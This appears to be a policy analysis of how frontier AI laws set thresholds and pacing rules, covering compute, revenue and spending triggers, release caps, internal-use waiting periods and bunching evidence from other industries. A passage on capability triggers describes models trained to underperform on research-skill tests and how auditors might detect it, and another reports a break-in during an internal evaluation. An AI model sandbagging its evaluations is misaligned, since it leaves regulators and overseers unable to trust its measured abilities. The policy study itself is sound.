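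The EU's different definition of harm probably mattered more than its lower compute line. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, developers make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is injured. If California had used a similar definition, it might have received a report with its 10^26 line unchanged, provided the models were above it.

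The EU's rules still left much to OpenAI's discretion. GovAI notes that they do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The Commission could fine these developers only from 2 August 2026, days after the break-in. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use that power, or whether the prospect of a fine makes anyone train smaller models.

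### Making revenue the trigger

Since a compute threshold can miss a frontier model, lawmakers have also tried attaching duties to the company. California's SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for companies above a $500 million revenue threshold. In Fortune (2025), Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, called worries about start-ups "overblown", because the law covered only training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate was high even then, since Clark had put the cost of a 10^26-operation run at about $104 million the year before, and the cost keeps falling. Over time, the law will have to rely more on the revenue threshold to spare small companies.

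SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company faces no fine under the statute even if it ignores the lighter duties that apply to it.

Revenue is easier for outsiders to check than compute, at least for listed companies, but it has little to do with danger. California's law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not be a large developer until January 2028, so it could spend its year of fastest growth under the lighter duties.

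Under the rule on affiliates, a cloud company with a large minority stake in a laboratory isn't an affiliate if it doesn't control the laboratory. Suppose customers pay $900 million a year to use the laboratory's model through the cloud company, which keeps half and pays the laboratory the rest as a royalty. The laboratory's revenue is $450 million, below the line. If it had sold the same service directly, its revenue would have been well above the line. Laboratories already sell through cloud companies for ordinary business reasons, so it would be hard to prove that one had chosen the arrangement to avoid the law.

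California has not settled which companies to cover. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) counts this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

### Making spending the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the threshold on spending. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or that plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could choose to count only compute spending.

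Supporters of regulating companies by their spending argue that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini was far smaller than o1 but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule based on OpenAI's budget would have covered both models without counting operations. Supporters also argue that lawmakers without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in how it trains models.

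Their other reason is that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may also combine dozens of small models, each below the threshold, into one powerful system.

The Hugging Face case fits this argument fairly well. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that industry critics blame many of 2026's incidents on lax security at the companies. If they are right, the number of operations used in training was irrelevant, and regulators should have examined how the developer contained its tests.

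A spending rule would cover frontier Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because Anthropic spends well over $1 billion. But bringing every OpenAI model under SB 53 would not by itself have made the break-in reportable. California would also have had to change the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

A big laboratory could hardly get under a spending threshold by redesigning its models. The threshold applies to the whole company, so making one model smaller wouldn't help, and cutting the budget from $10 billion to $1 billion would mean no longer competing at the frontier. Only companies near the threshold would be tempted to get under it. If Slemrod's ranking of responses to tax applies here, they would start by changing when they spend and how they account for it.

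A developer could spend $1.9 billion on a project between July and the following June, divide it evenly between the two calendar years, and stay under $1 billion in each. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window makes this much harder. Developers could also exploit the definition of spending. Laboratories pay researchers partly in shares and sometimes receive computing time in return for equity. Unless the law assigns a value to the shares and computing time, a company could do far more research than its recorded spending suggests.

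The sample definition also covers only research aimed at broad, human-like abilities. It might exclude a company spending $2 billion on a specialised biology model, even though such a model could be among the most dangerous.

The more serious weakness is that efficiency gains undermine spending rules as well as compute rules. At Clark's prices, nine training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year would cost about $940 million. Salaries and experiments would push a company's total over $1 billion, but a company that concentrated on a single model, or built on another developer's published weights, could stay far below that. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that small companies are exempt by design, partly because regulators have limited staff and expertise. The exemption works as long as the worst risks come from the biggest spenders, but it fails if a small company can cheaply copy last year's frontier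 models.

Some company-based rules could also encourage developers to move. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed ballot initiative to create a state commission for "frontier AI companies", a term defined partly by whether a company does substantial AI research in California. A company could respond by moving its researchers to another state and still sell the same models to Californians.

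The proposals' supporters have interests too. According to Ziosi, Ball has joined OpenAI since writing the Carnegie paper. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the later Carnegie report, has joined Anthropic. Neither fact refutes the arguments, and a $1 billion threshold would cover both companies.

### Whether anyone has stayed below a line on purpose

There is no public evidence that a developer has kept a model below a legal threshold to avoid regulation. Brookings reported a concern that companies would do this, and Ball and Ramakrishnan identified an incentive to do so, but both are predictions.

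McCandlish's disclosure is the closest thing to a suspicious case, but avoidance is a weak explanation for it. Anthropic already has the company-level duties, so keeping one more model below 10^26 spares it little more than a transparency report of a kind it publishes anyway. Anthropic has also proposed a lower threshold. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to propose one that covers the models it had kept small, unless it expected the proposal to fail.

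Saving money explains the pattern better than avoiding regulation does. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5. No American law then in force gave OpenAI a legal reason to economise, because the Biden order had been revoked and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53. The European threshold was so much lower that a model of this class would probably have crossed it anyway.

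The Hugging Face case isn't evidence of avoidance either. OpenAI escaped the reporting duty because the legislature's definition of harm left out a serious accident in which nobody was hurt, not because the company had chosen a particular size of model.

The record so far shows thresholds that missed their targets, but no evidence that developers deliberately avoided them. It would look much the same if a few had. Developers don't publish the training compute totals that would reveal a cluster of models just below 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates are too rough to show one. Internal planning documents would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

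California could collect the missing figures at little cost by requiring developers to file the total compute for every model above 10^25 FLOP and how they counted it. One new state law sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and another creates a registry of AI auditors. Either could supply people to check the figures.

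## What the proposals to limit releases would do

The laws described above let a company release as many models as it likes, provided it files the reports. A release limit would restrict when it could release them. No law has yet imposed such a limit on frontier models, so this section relies on the wording of the proposals, analysis of how companies could get round them, and simulations of their effects.

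The simplest design would allow each developer one new frontier model a year, but the most detailed proposals of 2026 take different approaches. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers four options for slowing American AI development, from a temporary pause to a ceiling on risk. None of them limits the number of releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, including risk assessments and a "speed limit" on how companies use their models rather than on releases. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) does discuss a ban on new deployments, but only as a blunt measure that alarmed politicians might choose if nobody had prepared a better one.

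Amodei and the AI Futures Project worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then speed up the work further. This can happen before a company releases anything. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

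### What each proposal restricts

| Proposal | What it restricts | When the clock starts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much more capable frontier model to improve future ones | Presumably the end of training, as in Anthropic's version | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | Using a model that advances the frontier in research to make future models more capable | End of training | 14 days |
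| AI Futures Project | Using any recent model to do or assist AI research | End of training | About 9 months |
| Yearly release cap | Releasing a new model | The previous release | 12 months |

Under Amodei's plan, a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces both of Amodei's versions, which differ in wording. The proposed law covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a small improvement is exempt. Anthropic's own rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If that means the industry's frontier, a company in second place could build a model that is far better than its last one but only matches the leader's, and not have to wait.

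The end of training isn't a precise moment either. Suppose pre-training finishes on 1 March and six weeks of reinforcement learning follow. A 14-day period starting on 1 March would end four weeks before the model was finished. If every further round of training restarted the period, a company that updated its model every two weeks could never use it for research. A law would have to specify which version of the model counts and whether researchers may use unfinished versions.

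The nine-month rule avoids one of these difficulties because it is based on a model's age and doesn't require measuring capability. It is broader than Amodei's proposal because it also covers models that are no better than their predecessors.

Leicht divides ways of slowing AI into input limits, which reduce the resources for development; safety gates, which halt development until a developer meets some standard; and speed limits, which restrict how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. The waiting period, which Amodei calls a speed limit, fits better as an input limit because it takes away a research tool but lets companies progress as fast as they can without it. A yearly release cap fits none of the three well because it restricts publication rather than development.

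Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more direct limit on inputs. From January 2027, companies would use at most 15% of their compute to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway self-improvement) by about a year. Leicht grants that such limits are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are "fairly easy to game".

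### How much time a wait buys

Researchers can carry on with the previous model during a waiting period, so the cost depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose the old model makes research *a* times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model makes it *b* times as fast. A wait of W days then sets the work back by

W × (1 − a/b)

days, counted at the new model's speed. If a is 1.8 and b is 2, a 60-day wait costs 6 days. If the new model is a big leap, with a at 2 and b at 4, the same wait costs 30 days.

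The rule therefore slows research most when self-improvement is fastest. Lifland and colleagues count this as a political advantage of their nine-month version, since people who doubt that AI will take off should expect little harm from it. A nine-month lag would slow research more than a 60-day one in any case, because the wait is longer and the permitted model is further behind.

Limiting releases would delay each new generation of models by some days, and the delays would add up. Two posts estimate the total delay: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI means artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

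| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | 37 days |

Both columns come from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which the post calls generous. Amodei's wording exempts small improvements, so the real delay could be shorter.

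Amodei's September essay argued that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock, who quote it, estimate that a 60-day wait would add only about four months. Häggström, a mathematician who wants companies to stop outright, calculates more simply that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. That is more than twice the 37 days in the simulation, because he assumes that no progress happens during the wait.

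Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei calls this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's simulation, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both claims can be true because six weeks is a long time to fall behind a competitor, but the company's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and can use them in January.

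### The case for fewer releases

Most of the argument for release limits concerns what other people could do with the extra time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of Amodei's essays, argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Anthropic says it used its recent delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Outsiders can't tell how many of those issues it would have fixed without the delay.

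A yearly cap on releases would not guarantee time for testing, because a company could finish a model the day before its annual release date and put it out untested. A mandatory wait between the end of training and release would give testers a definite period, as the voluntary 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are supposed to do.

The cap is more useful to people who have to deal with a model after its release. Leicht's example is cybersecurity, where defenders may still be coping with one powerful model when a freely downloadable equivalent appears. Legislatures have a similar problem, because passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models lasts. With one release a year, a committee could at least hold hearings on a model while it was still the newest.

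Releasing models less often also makes each release a larger jump in capability. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year on some capability scale, and the company releases its best model whenever the rules allow.

| Months since the last yearly release | Internal model | Public model, quarterly releases | Public model, one release a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
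| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Just under 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Replacing quarterly releases with a single yearly release increases each jump in the public model from 3 points to 12. The internal model gets up to 12 points ahead of the public one, and the average gap between them rises from 1.5 points to 6.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives an idea of how big such a step would be. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 eleven months later, a rate of about 12 points a year. Under a yearly cap, users and defenders would meet a jump of roughly that size in one day, without any experience of the models in between. Small steps let people discover a model's faults while the faults are still minor, and a yearly cap would lose much of that benefit. The cap might also slow internal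 progress, since a company with nothing new to sell has less money for research, and the jump would then be smaller than 12 points.

Defenders might not get a year without stronger public models either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts openly available models four to eight months behind closed ones. If the gap is six months and the cap doesn't bind the companies behind the open models, some of which are Chinese, then open models in the example above start 6 points behind the capped public model, draw level after six months, and are 6 points ahead by the next release. They would probably advance more slowly than this, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models, as Lifland and colleagues point out, and a release cap would leave Chinese companies with less to distil. A wait on internal use wouldn't have that effect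 unless it also slowed releases.

### What would count as a release

A yearly cap on releases needs a definition of a new model, and companies could get around any definition. Version names would not work, since a company can call a completely new model 5.3 instead of 6.

The law could count only models that come from a new pre-training run. Inspectors could check that fairly easily, but nothing the developer did to an existing model would count towards the limit. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and owed its advantage to further training and longer reasoning, so it wouldn't have counted.

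Counting every change to the weights as a release would close that gap but create a worse problem. A company that found a dangerous fault in March might have to leave it in place until the following January. Legislators would presumably exempt safety fixes, which would give companies a reason to describe improvements as fixes. Some changes are both, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and more useful.

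A rule about weights would also be hard to enforce. Developers mostly run their models on computers they control, so they can replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone. Outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and notice when the answers change, but they can't easily tell whether the developer has retrained the model or only rewritten its system prompt.

Better tools can improve a product without changing its model's weights, so a company barred from releasing a new model until January could spend the year improving the software around the old one. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" might cover this, because it includes added features that require a new risk assessment. But the developer would usually be the first to judge whether an assessment was necessary, and under a cap, deciding that it was could cost the developer a year's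 sales.

One launch can also include several models. If the whole family counts as one release, a company can bring out a general model along with ten specialised ones. If each model counts separately, a small one that runs on a phone uses up as much of the allowance as the flagship.

Limited previews present a similar choice. Anthropic's own pause applies to the *general* release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If a yearly cap also covered only general releases, a company could offer each new model as a "preview" to thousands of business customers and never make it generally available. If the cap counted any access by outsiders, giving a model to a government testing institute would use up the year's release. A cap on the number of outside users, with testers exempt, would be more sensible, though it would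 require choosing another arbitrary number.

Companies could also multiply their allowances by releasing models through affiliates or partners. California's rule on affiliates would be a model for counting a corporate group's releases together, but it wouldn't cover independent partners. A laboratory could publish a model's weights in January, and other companies could release improved versions throughout the year under their own names and allowances. Counting those versions against the original developer would make it responsible for work it doesn't control. Meta, for example, would be responsible for tens of thousands of models based on Llama.

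If the law allowed one release per calendar year, a company could release one model on 31 December and another the next day. This is the easiest problem to fix, and the limit should run for twelve months from each release. Companies would still race to have their best model ready for the one release they were allowed in that period.

### Models that nobody releases

None of these definitions covers a model that stays inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, so a release cap would not have prevented it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. According to the same column, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies'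 most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

A release cap might even make internal use more attractive, because a company that can't sell its newest model can still use it to build the next one. The waiting periods address this problem. Lifland and colleagues expect the nine-month rule to produce a "negative internal-public gap", meaning the public gets a model before the developer's own researchers may use it. Outsiders would then have months to find the model's faults before it helped design a successor.

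Adding a limit of one release a year could eliminate the public's head start over a company's own researchers. If a company finished a model just after its annual release, its researchers could use the model after nine months, but the public would wait twelve. With quarterly releases, the public would get it at least six months before the researchers.

The rules would also need to cover some outside users. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish lags that bind only the developer from "uniform" lags that also bind outside users. Under the first kind, a company could release a model on the day it finished training, and a rival could immediately use it for AI research while the developer waited. The post's judgment is that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that combining them would be ideal.

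Any limit on internal use requires someone to decide what counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors judge from a model's activity whether it was conducting or assisting such research. They would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if these made the rule too complicated or easy to game. Exempt work is hard to separate from restricted work because a model that finds bugs in training code helps a safety experiment and a larger training run equally.

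The company's researchers could also evade a delay on internal deployment by running the new model on machines that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regulators therefore can't verify a delay without checking how the company uses its computers. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report what share of their compute goes to research, safety and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports.

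In the full web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which companies would log each job with its owner, model, data and hours of chip time, then sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Their main worries include the use of computers outside the company and mislabelled research, both of which they note can occur without any intent to deceive. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat, though no company has yet tested that estimate.

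By comparison, a release is easy to observe, which is the best practical argument for a release cap. But the cap is easy to monitor because it doesn't cover the activity that worries its supporters most.

### Using capability as the trigger

Amodei's proposed wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to measure capability and decide how large an increase is significant. Lifland and colleagues suggest using the ECI for similar purposes, including in a version of their rule that would bar models above a certain score from AI research.

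The ECI puts many benchmarks on a single scale, using the kind of statistical method that Ho and colleagues developed. It works even when two models haven't been tested on all the same benchmarks, but it isn't precise enough to detect small improvements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 (90% confidence interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 scored 147.1 the following month (145.3 to 148.5), so their intervals overlap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an interval nearly 7 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro. A regulator using the ECI to decide whether a model was 3 points better than the last would often have no clear answer, though a 12-point rise would be much easier to establish.

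Companies could also divide a large improvement into small ones. If the wait applied to any model at least 3 points better than the developer's previous one, a developer could release five successive models that each gained 2.9 points, for a total of 14.5, without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

A limit in points per year raises another problem, because the normal rate of progress changes. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. A limit set at the 2023 pace would have restricted nobody in 2023 and roughly halved progress after April 2024. Supporters might say this is the purpose of a speed limit. However, the size of the change depends on the measure. Growth in METR's index, which is based on how long a task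 AI can complete, sped up by only 40%, and about six months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures for this reason.

A limit would give developers, who normally want high scores, a reason to want low ones. They could train a model to underperform when it was tested for skill at AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could detect this by training the model further on such tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by searching the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. They also recommend private benchmarks, which would be harder for companies to prepare for. Companies have a commercial reason to show the full ability of models they sell, which makes deliberate underperformance less of a risk for public models, but that reason doesn't apply to internal ones.

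Even an honestly measured ECI score could understate a model's ability to do AI research. The ECI averages many skills, so a company could keep a model's score down by concentrating on its research ability and letting its general knowledge lag. A test of research ability would be a better trigger than a general index for a rule about self-improvement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they better understand how their models behave (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate. Pachocki gives no level for the first limit and no starting date.

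Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the standard definition,

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. In the figures OpenAI has published, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8, so OpenAI must be using a different scale.

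The measure has advantages for a regulator because it changes smoothly and a developer can track it throughout pre-training, so a limit could stop a run before it finished. But the range from fluent conversation to new results on open mathematical problems spans only about a fifth of a point on OpenAI's scale. A limit would therefore need to be set to two or three decimal places, and every company would have to use the same test text and scoring method.

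A company could worsen its model's score by making the model less confident in all its predictions. The model would still rank possible tokens in the same order, but its perplexity would rise. An auditor with access to the probabilities could correct for that. Leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data would be harder to detect. For example, if the test contained a lot of poetry, a company could train on less poetry and more code, and get a worse score from a model that was better at AI research.

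The more serious weakness is that perplexity mainly reflects pre-training. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve problem-solving without making a model any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stop at the perplexity limit and put its remaining effort into later training, tools and longer reasoning. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover all three, so the proposal would probably rely more on them than on perplexity.

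### Who gains from slowing down

David Sacks, who criticised Anthropic's 10^25 proposal, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use cannot. VandeHei and Allen give the counterargument that small models also carry risks, particularly if users can download and alter them.

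That reply explains why a law might cover small models, but it doesn't make compliance cheaper. A better answer is that Sacks's point applies to some of Amodei's principles much more than others. Audits and resident evaluators have fixed costs, but a waiting period for frontier models wouldn't affect a company that doesn't train them.

A yearly release cap would be more open to the charge that it favours established companies. A start-up whose first model disappointed people would have to wait a year to replace it, while an established company could keep earning money from its existing customers. But a cap would also give companies that are a few months behind the leader time to match its public model, so the leader might lose the most.

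Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call to slow down may be sincere and still be strategically useful to the leading laboratories, which would gain time to deal with problems that fast progress has created for them. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture whenever it argues for regulation. The companies' motives don't determine whether a rule would work, but they are a reason not to let the companies write the definitions, since the definition of "general" release or "significantly greater" capability could determine whom the rule binds.

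Competition also helps explain why voluntary limits stay short. Anthropic adopted a 14-day limit when Amodei, its chief executive, was recommending 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should wait regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei wants the law to bind every company. Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House.

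An American law wouldn't bind China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the White House as reluctant to lose its lead, and quotes Amodei's view that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Amodei compares an international limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. A waiting period inside a foreign laboratory would be much harder to verify than the number of missiles, which inspectors could count.

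Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so a wait of two or three months wouldn't use up the lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's roughly nine-to-one advantage in AI compute matters more than its research lead. More compute lets a country run more experiments and more AI workers, so the United States could slow down and still recover its position. The argument depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate.

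## What thresholds in other industries have done

The frontier AI laws are too new to show how developers will respond to their thresholds. Better evidence comes from employers, listed companies, carmakers and fishing crews, who have dealt with similar limits for much longer.

### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. To measure it, economists compare the number they observe near the line with the number they would expect without it. They estimate the expected number by fitting a smooth curve to firms further away, where the rule should make little difference, and extending the curve across the line. If the curve predicts 100 firms at some size and the records show 160, the excess is

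(160 − 100) / 100 = 60%

There should also be a shortage just past the line, where the extra firms would otherwise have been.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains how bunching, where firms cluster just below a threshold, can show what a rule costs. There would be no bunching if the rule cost nothing, and a lot if it were expensive. A small amount is harder to interpret, because the rule may be cheap to follow or firms may find it hard to change their size.

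The method can also miss effects far from the line. Finland's payroll-tax jump, for example, left about 18% fewer firms than expected above its threshold, and the shortage extended to firms more than eight times that size.

### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget) and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and report its labour contracts to the government every month. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates cover manufacturing in 2000.

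The number of firms with n employees usually follows a power law, falling in proportion to n^(−β). With the study's estimate of about 1.8 for β, there should be only 3.6% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. But the tax records show a spike at 49 and a sharp drop at 50, and the regular pattern resumes only at about 59. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

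Beyond 59 employees, the curve has the same slope but is lower, as if the duties made every worker more expensive. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour, partly offset by a fixed saving that they can't fully explain. The net cost of hiring the 50th worker is €6,700, about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay and roughly 0.4% of the firm's payroll. The 2.3% figure depends on an assumption about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and other assumptions give figures from 0.7% to 5.9%.

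The study estimates the total loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly and 1.3% if they adjust fully. With full adjustment, firms being the wrong size accounts for a loss of only 0.02% of GDP, and nearly all the rest is the cost of carrying out the duties. Even widespread bunching may therefore do little economic damage by itself.

But employers supplied the headcounts on those tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated them from payroll records, using the same definition of size, and the spike at 49 disappeared. At the threshold, the share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70%. Firms with 50 employees were suddenly more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which careless counting wouldn't explain.

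A false headcount on a tax return carried no tax penalty, but payroll errors could bring heavy fines. The legal definition of size was also very complicated. According to Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, calculating it exactly required details of contracts that even official records didn't fully include. Unions and employees therefore tended to rely on the published figure. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared number passed 49, but hardly changed where the real number did. Firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others.

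Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much, because France threatened fines and prison for lying and employed 2,190 inspectors. They got similar cost estimates from payroll data, since the estimates depend mainly on the lower curve above the line, not the spike. They also found that investment per worker rose just below 50, which suggests that firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But a firm that understates its workforce also appears to invest more per worker. The payroll evidence is more convincing about the spike, though it doesn't settle whether the duties have wider effects on firm size.

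### American companies worth just under $75 million

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts reliable, and requires an outside auditor to report on that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by people who don't control the company, was below $75 million.

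Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this line as a natural experiment, because companies on one side had to comply while those on the other could wait. Compliance made companies report earnings more cautiously, but it cost enough to reduce the market value of small firms. Their audit fees doubled in the first year, according to an earlier draft of Iliev's paper cited in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008).

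Gao and colleagues looked for steps companies took to stay exempt. They collected 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth up to $150 million and compared exempt companies with covered ones between 2003 and 2005. They then subtracted the difference between equivalent groups in 1999–2001, before the act, to remove lasting differences between small and larger companies.

| What exempt companies did | Estimated difference | Compared with |
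|---|---|---|
| Stayed below $75 million the next year | 8.5 percentage points more likely | Covered companies |
| Changed their investment (float of $45 million or more) | Lower by 3.3% of total assets | Smaller exempt companies |
| Paid cash to shareholders (float of $45 million or more) | 3.2 points more likely | Smaller exempt companies |
| Changed the number of shares held by outsiders (float of $45 million or more) | About 4% lower | Smaller exempt companies |
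| Published bad news in the quarter when the float was measured | Bad news' share of all good and bad news 29 points higher | Covered companies |

Some of these changes, such as the lower investment, were real and lasting. Others affected only the measurement, which was taken once a year, on the last trading day of the second fiscal quarter. A company could stay exempt if its share price was low enough that day. The result for bad news comes from only 175 observations, but *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, by Nondorf, Singer and You, also found that companies near the line temporarily reduced their market value in the second quarter.

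Companies also had reason to be careful because crossing the threshold was hard to undo. Until December 2005, a covered company could stop being covered only if both its float and its revenue stayed below $25 million for two years in a row. The threshold may also have affected how companies raised money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) points out that issuing shares adds to the float but borrowing doesn't, so the threshold made debt relatively cheaper.

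Over a longer period, though, avoidance at this threshold was small. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, used about 161,000 yearly float figures from company filings between 1993 and 2015. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports no detectable bunching before the act, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. One plausible reason for the decline is that compliance became cheaper. The first companies to comply had to build their systems while the rules were still developing, and they competed for a limited supply of auditors.

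In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found significant bunching at several float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. They estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. That figure covers many rules, so it doesn't contradict the finding that companies largely stopped avoiding one of them. It also depends on a model of what companies give up by keeping their float down, a cost that Dharmapala regards as unobservable.

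The SEC added a revenue test in 2020 (*Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, Federal Register, 2020). A company can't lower its annual revenue by releasing bad news on a single day.

### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises, so a heavier car may use more fuel. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, applied the bunching method to car weights and found that carmakers had made vehicles heavier in response. They describe the distortions as large.

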